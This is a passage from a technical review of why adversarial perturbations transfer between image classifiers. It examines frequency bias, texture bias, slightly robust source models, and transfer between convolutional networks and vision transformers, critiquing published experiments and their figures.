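Smoothing the ResNet-50 source lowered the ResNet-101 target's accuracy under attack from 55.30 to 53.54 percent, a small change compared with the drop from 96.9 percent that the unsmoothed source had already caused. With 5,000 examples, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the difference of 1.76 points has an error of about 1 point if the two samples are independent. The error is smaller if both attacks used the same pictures, but two models fine-tuned with the same β would also differ somewhat by chance. Smoothing also lowered the target's accuracy by 0.9 to 1.3 points when the source and target were swapped and when the attack used a single step,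 so a small real effect is plausible.

The mildest smoothing of the ResNet-101 is an exception because it raised the target's accuracy by 0.58 points. Chang and colleagues suggest that this source's perturbations transferred less well because it had become more robust. The source's accuracy under PGD did rise slightly, from 33.9 to 35.5 percent. But the 0.58-point change is within the sampling error, so it may need no explanation.

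The suggestion does point to a confound. A rounded corner makes the gradient vary more steadily from one picture to the next, which helps an attack that follows gradients. At β = 0.8 and 0.7, PGD did far more damage to both source models, so the perturbations may have transferred better only because the attack worked better. For the ResNet-101, transfer is more closely related to how well the attack worked on the source than to the frequency ratio. At β = 0.8 the ratio was almost the same as without smoothing, yet the target's accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

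The results also do not fit the idea that perturbations transfer best between models with the same frequency bias. The ordinary ResNet-101 was much more sensitive to high frequencies than the ordinary ResNet-50, so smoothing the ResNet-50 made their biases less alike, yet transfer improved slightly. Either low-frequency perturbations transfer better to both models, or the steadier gradients caused the improvement.

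### Edge detectors and a less texture-biased target

Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, used an edge detector, HED, as the source model instead of a classifier. HED's designers built it by further training a VGG16 classifier. Cosgrove and Yuille computed perturbations, with a max-norm limit of 16/255, that made HED miss edges, report edges everywhere or produce any edge map unlike its original.

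Cosgrove and Yuille reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 75.6 to 37.2 percent with perturbations that added edges. When they used the same basic method to attack VGG16 as a classifier, the resulting perturbations reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy only to 71.4 percent. Accuracy was also 71.4 percent when they shuffled the pixels of the edge perturbations, so most of the original drop came from how those pixels were arranged.

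Classifiers evidently depend on some of the local patterns that an edge detector uses. But an edge detector produces an output for every pixel, so an attack on it has to disturb the whole picture, while an attack on a classifier only has to change one label. That difference could improve transfer even if the edge detector shared no more patterns with the target than VGG16 did.

To find out whether texture bias made the ResNet-50 vulnerable, they repeated the attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet, where texture does not predict the label. This changes the target's preference instead of the source's:

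| Attack on the edge detector | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| Any different edge map | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| Remove edges | 45.5% | 51.8% |
| Add edges, with random resizing | 35.0% | 48.8% |

The second network resisted two of the three attacks better and the third worse. If texture bias caused the vulnerability in general, it should have resisted all three better. Cosgrove and Yuille infer from the accuracies that removing or adding edges disturbs texture more, while the general attack disturbs shape more, but they did not measure how much each perturbation changed either. Training on Stylized-ImageNet can also change a network's frequency sensitivity, which may affect how it responds to particular perturbations.

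### Varying image style in the source

In *StyLess*, Liang and Xiao (2023) tried to make the attack rely less on the source model's response to image style. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each recording how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Liang and Xiao define style as the mean and standard deviation of the values in each channel. For example, changing a channel's mean from 2 to 5 and its standard deviation from 1 to 2 turns the values (1, 3, 1, 3) into (3, 7, 3, 7). This changes the style but keeps the high and low values in the same positions.

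At each step of the attack, Liang and Xiao made ten altered copies of the source model. In each copy, they replaced the style values in an early layer with a random mixture drawn mostly from another picture, and they required the copy to classify the original picture correctly. They added the gradients of all ten copies to that of the unaltered source. With a ResNet-50 source and a max-norm limit of 16/255, this raised the success rate of the basic iterated attack on six other ordinary networks by 15 to 22 percentage points. On InceptionV3, it rose from 46.2 to 68.3 percent.

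If the models shared a preference for texture, we would expect the reverse, since channel statistics capture much of an image's texture. Liang and Xiao conclude that a source model's response to style is largely specific to that model and hinders transfer. They also found that during an ordinary attack the loss rose faster on the unaltered source than on the altered copies. However, an attack designed for one network should work less well on altered copies of it, even if the alteration doesn't involve style.

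Averaging over several sources is known to improve transfer because it cancels peculiarities of individual models. In these experiments, transfer to ordinary networks improved with one altered copy and further with more. Changing the spread mattered much more than changing the mean. Liang and Xiao point out that the added layer multiplies the gradient by the spread, so random spreads also give the channels random weights in the attack. An earlier method, Ghost Networks, varies a source through its skip connections and dropout layers, without reference to style. A comparison with ten copies altered equally strongly but without reference to style would show how much of the gain comes from style.

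### Slightly robust sources

Adversarial training usually shifts gradients towards low frequencies and raises shape scores, so it changes both preferences at once. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared ResNet-50 sources trained to resist perturbations of different Euclidean sizes. Their attacks were targeted, which means they succeeded only when the target gave one particular wrong label. The table gives success rates on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a max-norm limit of 16/255:

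| Target | Ordinary source | Source trained at size 0.1 | Source trained at size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A perturbation of size 0.1, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, changes each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. Training the source model against such perturbations nearly doubled attack success on VGG16. Training it at size 1 gave lower success than training at size 0.1 on all three convolutional targets, and lower success than ordinary training on DenseNet-121.

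A shift towards low frequencies could explain part of the improvement, but the attack blurred the gradient at each step, whichever source model it used. The blur removed much of the fine detail from the ordinary model's gradients too, although the sign operation puts some back. Something besides the removal of high frequencies probably contributed.

Springer and colleagues compared the networks' internal representations. They perturbed one picture until the source's last layer before the output represented it much like a second picture, then measured how similarly the target represented the perturbed picture and the second one. With VGG16 as the target, the cosine similarity was 0.33 for an ordinary source, 0.53 for a source trained on adversarial perturbations of size 0.1, and 0.33 for one trained at size 5. For EfficientNet-B4, the values were 0.09, 0.24 and 0.07. (Only values for the same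 target are comparable, because networks differ in how similarly they represent unrelated pictures.) Ordinary networks seem to share few features, or only a few very vulnerable ones, while slightly robust networks seem to use features that many other networks also use.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon had suggested a reason earlier that year, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). They proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, recognisable patterns, such as the nose of a dog. Several parts may predict "dog" equally well, so one network may learn the nose while another learns the ears. A robust network has to use the larger pattern, which contains the parts that both ordinary networks rely on.

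To test this, they repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, using a fixed wrong label for each class, but tested the new networks on images rebuilt to contain mainly robust features. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, accuracy should have matched guessing. It was 11 to 14 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10, and 22 to 24 percent on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11. The connection is weak on CIFAR-10 and clearer on ImageNet.

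### What else adversarial training changes

The 2023 paper *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* derives a lower bound on transfer that depends on two properties adversarial training may change. These are the similarity between the source's and target's gradients and the smoothness of the source, meaning how little its gradient changes between nearby images. Transfer would peak at slight robustness if training with small perturbations made the source smoother and training with larger ones made its gradient less similar to the target's.

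The source's and target's gradients can become more similar without any shift in frequency. Suppose the source's gradient is the sum of two orthogonal parts with the same frequency spectrum: a part of length 1 along a pattern that the target also uses, and a part of length 3 along a pattern that only the source uses. If the target's gradient lies wholly along the shared pattern, the cosine similarity is 1/√10, or 0.32. If adversarial training then shrinks the source-only part to length 1, the similarity rises to 1/√2, or 0.71, and a small perturbation of the same size along the source's gradient has 2.2 times the effect on the target. The spectrum of the source's gradient does not change, because both parts have the same spectrum.

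The size of the perturbation matters too, since by definition a small change cannot reverse a robust feature. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, the July 2026 study of transfer between defended models, PGD perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on only 5.6 percent of pictures at a max-norm limit of 4/255. At 16/255, PGD perturbations from an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, fooled four ordinary networks on 68 to 96 percent of pictures. Those from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three ordinary networks on only 3 to 9 percent at the same limit. The researchers warn that perturbations at 16/255 may damage the picture rather than exploit a weakness the networks share.

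### Robust and ordinary sources across architectures

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. For the transfer test they used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a max-norm limit of 16/255. The averages were:

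| Source | Target | Target's accuracy on clean pictures | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained sources had an advantage of about 6 points against ordinary targets and 35 points against adversarially trained targets. The advantage therefore depends heavily on whether the target had the same kind of training, as one would expect if adversarial training leads networks to rely on similar patterns.

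Between closely related ordinary networks, however, perturbations transferred better when the source had not been adversarially trained. Perturbations from an ordinary DenseNet-121 left an ordinary DenseNet-201 8.5 percent accurate, while those from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 left it 12.0 percent accurate. From EfficientNet-B0 to B7, the figures were 14.4 and 22.9 percent. Related networks seem to share some non-robust patterns that adversarial training removes. These patterns probably depend on the design, because perturbations from the ordinary DenseNet-121 left EfficientNet-B7 26.0 percent accurate, compared with 14.4 percent for those from the ordinary B0.

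Awad and colleagues attribute the advantage of robust sources to their relying on whole objects rather than texture. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. On a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feathers and patches of background. A few such maps cannot establish the cause of an advantage averaged over 32 pairs of models. The maps also don't show which frequencies a network uses, and the outline of a head contains plenty of fine detail.

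### How much ordinary networks share

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) compared the networks' gradients directly. It mapped each network's gradient by marking every pixel value 1, −1 or 0, depending on whether the gradient there was positive, negative or too small to count. It then computed the cosine similarity between two networks' maps, averaged over 100 pictures. The similarity was clearly positive for every pair of adversarially trained networks and close to zero for every pair that included an ordinary network. The ordinary networks were a ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and two vision transformers.

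Transfer followed the same pattern, though less sharply. PGD attacks at 4/255 made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other ordinary networks on 1.4 to 3.6 percent of pictures, while attacks made on one adversarially trained network fooled another on 1.4 to 13.6 percent. The contrast is larger in the researchers' preferred measure, which divides each transfer rate by the success rate of an attack that uses the target's own gradients. Such attacks succeed much less often on adversarially trained networks, so dividing by their success rate raises those networks' figures more.

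Adversarial training, which usually makes networks rely less on fine detail, made their maps agree more. This is a serious problem for the idea that ordinary networks share a strong preference for the same fine detail. Ordinary networks may all be sensitive to high frequencies, but if they responded to mostly the same patterns in the same places, their maps would agree.

A weak shared preference remains possible, and it may be enough for perturbations to transfer between ordinary networks. Suppose that two networks' gradients have the same sign at 50.5 percent of pixel values and opposite signs at 49.5 percent. The similarity of their maps is 0.01, which looks like zero. If agreement doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, a single gradient-sign step computed on the first network is a hundredth as effective on the second as a step computed on the second network itself. An ordinary network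 might give a wrong answer after a step of 0.1/255 along its own gradient. In the linear approximation, the transferred step would then need a size of 10/255, which is within the usual limit of 16/255. Perturbations can therefore transfer between ordinary networks whose gradients barely agree, because very small steps along a network's own gradient can change its answer.

The maps also combine all frequencies. If low frequencies held 5 percent of each gradient's energy and the two networks' gradients had a similarity of 0.3 there, this would add only 0.015 to the overall similarity. Taking the signs of the gradients could make it even harder to see. Two ordinary networks might therefore share a sensitivity to low frequencies that is barely visible in the maps, as well as the design-specific patterns that Awad and colleagues' related pairs seem to share.

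### An experiment that would isolate the cause

A better test would change the source model's frequency preference while keeping its other properties as constant as possible. An experimenter could do this with the gradient penalty that Krishnamachari and colleagues used to move a network's sensitivity from one frequency band to another. The experimenter would train networks of one architecture on the same pictures, using the penalty to make separate groups prefer low, middle or high frequencies. A control group would receive an equally strong penalty on frequencies scattered at random over the whole frequency plane, which should disturb training without favouring a band.

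The experimenter would train several networks in each group and compare only those with similar accuracy, similarly steady gradients and similar resistance to direct attacks. The attacks should have a fixed Euclidean size and avoid the sign operation, which moves energy between frequency bands. The targets would be separately trained networks with preferences for low, middle and high frequencies, plus some ordinary networks.

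Testing every source group on every target group would help distinguish two explanations. If perturbations transfer because the source and target prefer the same band, each target group should be most vulnerable to sources that share its preference. If low-frequency sources transfer better for a general reason, such as steadier gradients, they should transfer best to every target group. The results for the ordinary targets would show which band matters most for transfer between ordinary networks. Computing the cosine similarity of the gradients within each band would show whether networks that prefer the same band are also sensitive to the same patterns within it.

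Texture needs a different control, because style transfer also alters an image's colours and frequencies. An experimenter could use style transfer to build two training sets in which every photograph takes on the texture of another. In the first set, the texture would come from a photograph of the same class, so it would still predict the label. In the second, it would come from a photograph of a random class. Both sets would contain the same range of textures and the same traces of style transfer. If a shared reliance on texture causes transfer, perturbations made on networks trained on the first set should transfer better to ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

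## Transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers

Researchers can train convolutional networks and vision transformers on the same photographs, so measuring transfer between them is a rough test of what causes it. A convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, whereas a transformer can combine information from opposite corners of a picture in its first attention layer. Transfer rates should drop sharply between the two families if the convolutional design causes transfer, but much of the transfer should remain if predictive patterns in the photographs cause it.

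### Differences besides locality

The test is rough partly because the two designs overlap. The first layer of a transformer is a kind of convolution, and in the widely used ViT-B/16 its filters are 16 pixels wide, the same width as the patches. Other transformers resemble convolutional networks more closely. Swin restricts attention to local windows, PiT shrinks its grid of patches between stages, and Visformer uses ordinary convolutions in its early layers. Perturbations could therefore transfer to these models because of shared design as well as shared data.

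Training recipes also differ. When Awad and colleagues adversarially trained both families on ImageNet, the recipe they used for convolutional networks made the transformers less accurate. They trained the transformers with a different optimiser, for a fixed 300 epochs, and on random crops, which they did not use for the convolutional networks. Hermann and colleagues found that random crops can strengthen texture bias, so the recipe may change the preferences that the comparison is meant to isolate.

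Many published transformers were also pretrained on a larger photograph collection before training on ImageNet. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tried to separate the effects of data and design in networks that detect manipulated images. For one attack, transfer depended more on whether the source and target had the same backbone (the main body of the network), while for another it depended more on whether they had the same pretraining and training data. This suggests that the relative importance of design and data may depend on the attack, although each detector was trained only once, so chance differences between runs may have affected the result.

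### Transfer rates

Early measurements gave conflicting impressions of how well perturbations transfer between the two families. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes transfer between transformers and other networks as "unexpectedly low". *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), which used the fast gradient sign method, reports little transfer from convolutional networks to transformers but more in the other direction. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced an attack that ignores the gradient through the attention weights and perturbs only some of the patches at each step. Its perturbations transferred across "very wide architectural gaps", and the paper suggests that the biases of the two families differ less than one might expect.

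The February 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues shows how much the choice of attack matters. The source is ResNet-50, the max-norm limit is 16/255, and the table averages the success rates over the targets in each family:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient-sign step | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 29.3% | 12.3% |
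| Iterated, with momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| GRA | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% |

Momentum adds a running total of earlier gradients to each step. MEF looks for perturbations that keep the loss high even after small further changes, and OPS computes gradients under many random transformations and perturbations.

OPS had nearly equal success rates against the two families, but rates near 100 percent leave little room for a gap. Comparing odds, or successes divided by failures, avoids this problem. For all six attacks, the odds of fooling a convolutional network were between 2.9 and 4.3 times the odds of fooling a transformer. Stronger attacks thus raised success against both families without consistently reducing this ratio. Much of the transfer persists across families, as the data-side explanation predicts, but the transformers' greater robustness needs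 another explanation.

Part of that advantage may be that these transformers are harder to fool whatever the source. The benchmark also includes attacks that use ViT as the source. One of them, TGR, damps extreme values in the gradient as it passes back through the transformer. It fooled the four convolutional networks on 68.9 percent of pictures on average and the three other transformers on 68.5 percent. The strongest, LL2S, fooled the same two groups on 84.3 and 85.8 percent. Perturbations made on ViT therefore transferred almost as well to convolutional networks as to other transformers. If convolutional networks are easier to fool, that could offset the benefit of attacking a similar design, and it would also help explain the lopsided transfer researchers saw in 2021. However, the attacks on ViT were designed for transformers, so their rates are not directly comparable with those in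 the table.

Attacking several convolutional networks at once gives clearer evidence that they share patterns with transformers. When Wang, Ge and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, the average success rate against four transformers was 54.4 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for a momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone. Combining source networks favours perturbations that work on all of them. If those networks shared only features specific to convolutional networks, these perturbations should be no better at fooling transformers than perturbations computed on one network.

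The attack with momentum had a success rate of 14.5 percent on ViT, 22.5 percent on PiT, 26.2 percent on Visformer and 28.1 percent on Swin. The architectural account predicts this order, since ViT has the least in common with a convolutional network. But success rates varied even more among the convolutional targets, from 37.4 percent on Inception-v3 to 57.9 percent on VGG-16, so four transformers are too few to establish the trend.

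Attacks between adversarially trained networks also transfer better within a family than across families. In experiments by Awad and colleagues, these attacks reduced the target's accuracy to 9.0 percent when both networks were convolutional and to 12.0 percent when both were transformers. The overall average implies an accuracy of about 22 percent when the two networks came from different families.

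Transfer within a family also depends on the task and the family. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer rates of 91.1 to 93.4 percent between transformers that classify medical images, and 72 to 82.4 percent between convolutional networks. Transformers may share more patterns, or they may be easier to fool on these images.

### Frequencies that harm each family

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* proposed in 2021 that a difference in frequency bias could explain why perturbations lose some of their effect when transferred between convolutional networks and transformers. In this explanation, transformers rely less on high-frequency patterns, which vary more from model to model. A perturbation made for a convolutional network would then contain many patterns that have little effect on a transformer, while one made for a transformer would contain more patterns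 that both families use.

Chen and colleagues found such a difference in a low-pass experiment on CIFAR-10, published in June 2025. Perturbations harmed transformers even when the images kept only the lowest frequencies, but harmed convolutional networks only when the images kept higher frequencies too. The transformers were ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, and the attack was PGD with 20 steps and a max-norm limit of 8/255. They conclude that the harmful part of the perturbation lies in middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks, and in low and middle frequencies for transformers. They found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with three other attacks.

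This experiment varied the frequencies, but it tested each network only on perturbations computed on that same network. A transformer's own perturbations may have more low-frequency energy than a convolutional network's, as Ortega Caro and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, so the result does not show which frequencies in a convolutional network's perturbation would fool a transformer.

Image size may also matter. ViT-B/16 would cut a 32-pixel picture into only four patches, so researchers usually enlarge CIFAR-10 pictures for it. In a picture enlarged to 224 pixels, all the original detail lies in the lowest seventh of the frequency range. If Chen and colleagues filtered the pictures after enlarging them, the frequencies classed as low for the transformers included detail classed as high for the convolutional networks.

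The low-pass filter also removes detail that the network needs to recognise the object. Chen and colleagues avoided this in another test by swapping frequency bands between clean and attacked versions of the same picture, so that every picture kept its full range of detail. The middle and high frequencies of the attacked picture caused most of the errors in an ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of them in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. They ran the swap only on these two convolutional networks. Running it on transformers, with perturbations made on a convolutional network, would directly test which frequency bands are responsible for transfer between the two types of model.

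### How much a difference in spectrum can explain

In *Season* (August 2026), Wang, Gao and Xu measured the gradients of a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy was 1.75 for the ResNet-50 and 0.88 for the ViT-B/16. They attribute poor transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers largely to this mismatch.

The mismatch is smaller than it sounds. The two ratios mean that high frequencies hold 64 percent of the ResNet-50's gradient energy and 47 percent of the ViT-B/16's. Suppose the two gradients agree equally well in both bands, with a cosine similarity of c in each. By the formula for splitting transfer into bands, their overall similarity is

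[√(0.64 × 0.47) + √(0.36 × 0.53)] × c ≈ 0.99c.

With identical spectra it would be c. The difference between the two bands therefore weakens the perturbation's effect by only about 1 percent, though dividing the spectrum more finely could reveal a larger mismatch. Yet perturbations made on the ResNet-50 with momentum fooled a ResNet-101 on 90.4 percent of pictures and the ViT-B/16 on only 29.3 percent. Most of that gap must come from something else, such as different patterns within each band or a larger margin in the ViT-B/16.

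Measurements also differ on whether transformers favour low frequencies. *The Scissors Effect* found a lower high-frequency share in a vision transformer than in a ResNet-50, but Krishnamachari and colleagues found that an ImageNet transformer was most sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

### Smoothing and splitting the gradient

If low frequencies carry attacks from convolutional networks to transformers, smoothing the source's gradient should help. The translation-invariant method, TIM, does this by blurring the gradient before each step. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, it is otherwise the same as the attack with momentum, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the blur:

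| Target | Momentum only | Momentum and blurred gradient |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4% | 46.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4% | 38.9% |
| ViT | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 16.5% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 23.2% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 19.0% |

Blurring hardly changed the attack's success rate on ViT and lowered it on the other three transformers. It raised the success rate from 13.3 to 32.3 percent against DiffPure, a defence that cleans pictures with an image generator. The sign operation restores some fine detail after the blur, so the attack still contained some high frequencies. Even so, the drop on three transformers is hard to reconcile with the idea that high frequencies are useless against them.

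Wang, Gao and Xu also ran both versions on 5,000 photographs that their ResNet-50 source had classified correctly. Blurring the gradient lowered the success rate on five convolutional targets by 9 to 15 percentage points. The rate stayed at 29.3 percent on ViT-B/16 and fell from 45.7 to 31.6 percent on Swin. The fine detail in the gradient seems to help little against ViT-B/16, but about as much against Swin as against the convolutional networks.

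Their own method, Season, keeps both bands but treats them separately. At each step it:

1. blurs the gradient to obtain a low-frequency part, and subtracts this from the original to obtain a high-frequency part;
2. rescales both parts to a similar strength;
3. weakens the high-frequency part except where the picture matters least to the source model's answer;
4. builds up a separate perturbation from each part, with separate momentum and signs;
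5. removes from the high-frequency perturbation whatever overlaps with the low-frequency one, then adds the two and clips the sum to the limit.

They tested some of these components separately on 1,024 pictures, with momentum and a limit of 16/255:

| Version of the attack | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 89.5% | 29.9% | 39.6% |
| Separate bands | 89.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
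| All components | 93.2% | 35.1% | 42.0% |

(MLP-Mixer is a patch-based network that uses neither attention nor ordinary convolutions.)

Separating the bands raised the attack's success rate on ViT-B/16 by 4 points and barely changed it on ResNet-101. Wang, Gao and Xu infer that texture in the ordinary gradient obscures the low-frequency shape information that transformers need. But low frequencies are not the same as shape, and the separation also changed the step size. Each band's update moves every pixel by 2/255, so a pixel moves by 4/255 when the two updates agree and not at all when they disagree. More pixels may therefore end up at the limit, which could strengthen the attack. A stronger attack would have had little room to improve on ResNet-101, where it already succeeded on nine images in ten.

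They did not test either band alone, so their results cannot show which one produced the gain. Adding Season, which strengthens the little fine detail left after blurring, raised the blurred attack's success from 29.3 to 40.4 percent on ViT-B/16 and from 31.6 to 49.1 percent on Swin. High frequencies may therefore have contributed to transfer even to transformers, although Season's other components could also have helped.

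### Low-frequency perturbations that cross families

The strongest case for low frequencies comes from *Latent Transfer Attack*, published in March 2026. The attack spends 150 steps adjusting a picture's compressed code in the image generator Stable Diffusion to raise the source classifier's loss. Along the way, it randomly resizes and crops the decoded picture, and every ten steps it smooths the changes to the code. On 1,000 pictures with ResNet-50 as the source, the average success rates were:

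| Attack on ResNet-50 | Four other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 62.9% | 29.6% |
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 90.9% | 86.5% |

GI-FGSM is a version of the attack with momentum, while P2FA and BFA disrupt the source's internal features. The odds of fooling a convolutional network were about four times those of fooling a transformer for BFA, but only 1.6 times for Latent Transfer Attack, so the smaller gap here is not just an effect of success rates near 100 percent. With VGG-16 as the source, Latent Transfer Attack fooled every transformer on at least 93.7 percent of pictures.

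The researchers credit the perturbations' low frequencies for the transfer between families. But they measured the spectra only afterwards, on 100 of the pictures, and did not vary the frequencies while holding the rest of the attack fixed. Another possible explanation is that changes made through an image generator affect both families similarly because they follow the structure of real photographs, whatever their spectrum. DiffAttack also uses a generator, and it too had a small gap between the families, with odds 1.4 times as high for convolutional networks, although its perturbations were less concentrated in low frequencies.

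Perturbation size also complicates the comparison. Latent Transfer Attack penalises changes beyond 16/255 but does not forbid them. The average image quality reported for the attack corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20/255, which would be impossible if no pixel value changed by more than 16/255. Many of its perturbations must therefore have exceeded the nominal limit, which may explain some of its advantage over attacks that stay within it.

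One of the study's own tests comes closer to varying the frequencies. In a version without the random resizing or the penalty on size, smoothing the code lowered the average success rate from 96.8 to 82.0 percent. If smoothness made perturbations transfer, the rate should have risen. But smoothing also reduced the root-mean-square change from about 26/255 to 18/255, which could explain the drop. A fair test would compare decoded pictures from smoothed and unsmoothed codes that differ from the originals by the same amount.

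### Recognising pictures after texture is gone

The texture account, by contrast, predicts that transformers, if they rely more on shape, should classify pictures that have lost their texture but kept their outlines more accurately than convolutional networks do. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) tested this with an attack that searches for a large change to a picture that keeps the network's classification correct, whereas the usual attack searches for a small change that makes it incorrect. The attack lowers the loss for the correct label while keeping the picture at least a chosen Euclidean distance from the original.

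On CIFAR-10 the distances between the altered and original pictures went up to 16, a root-mean-square change of 74/255. The ResNet-18 used to make the altered pictures labelled all of them correctly, but five people in a pilot recognised only 8 percent of those at the largest distance. At a distance of 5, a measure of texture similarity between the altered and original pictures had fallen to zero, while the overlap between their edges was 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. At a distance of 16, the edge overlap was 0.31.

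Borji trained a small vision transformer and compared it with a second convolutional network on perturbed pictures made with a first convolutional network. Borji divided each network's accuracy on these pictures by its accuracy on the clean versions. At every distance from 2.5 upwards, the transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its accuracy than the second convolutional network. This is the opposite of what the texture account predicts.

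The surviving outlines may have been too damaged to help any network, even one that prefers shape. Borji trained a classifier on edge maps alone, and its accuracy fell from 60 percent on the original pictures to 19 percent at a distance of 5 and 10.5 percent at a distance of 16, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. Borji also took the transformer's shape bias from earlier work on other models instead of measuring it. The transformer was less accurate on clean pictures than the convolutional networks (83.2 percent, against 93.5 and 90.2), and it may have been worse at handling damaged pictures in general. Dividing by clean accuracy does not correct for that.

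The result also depends on which network made the pictures. At a distance of 12, the networks classified these shares correctly:

| Pictures made with | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| VGG-11 | 23% | 100% | 22% |
| Vision transformer | 13% | 16% | 100% |

The transformer did much worse than VGG-11 on pictures made with ResNet-18, but about as well as ResNet-18 on pictures made with VGG-11. Its average disadvantage at this distance therefore comes almost entirely from the pictures made with ResNet-18.

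A network can classify these pictures correctly without using the outlines, because the attack lowers the loss for the correct label and can therefore add patterns that the source network associates with that label. VGG-11 may have recognised half of ResNet-18's pictures because it responds to some of the same patterns, while the transformer responds to fewer. That would support the architectural account of transfer, although ResNet-18 showed no such advantage on VGG-11's pictures.

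Borji's experiment thus counts against the simple view that transformers rely on shape and convolutional networks on texture. It cannot show why ordinary adversarial perturbations transfer less well between the two families, because every alteration was large and served to preserve the correct label, not to change it.
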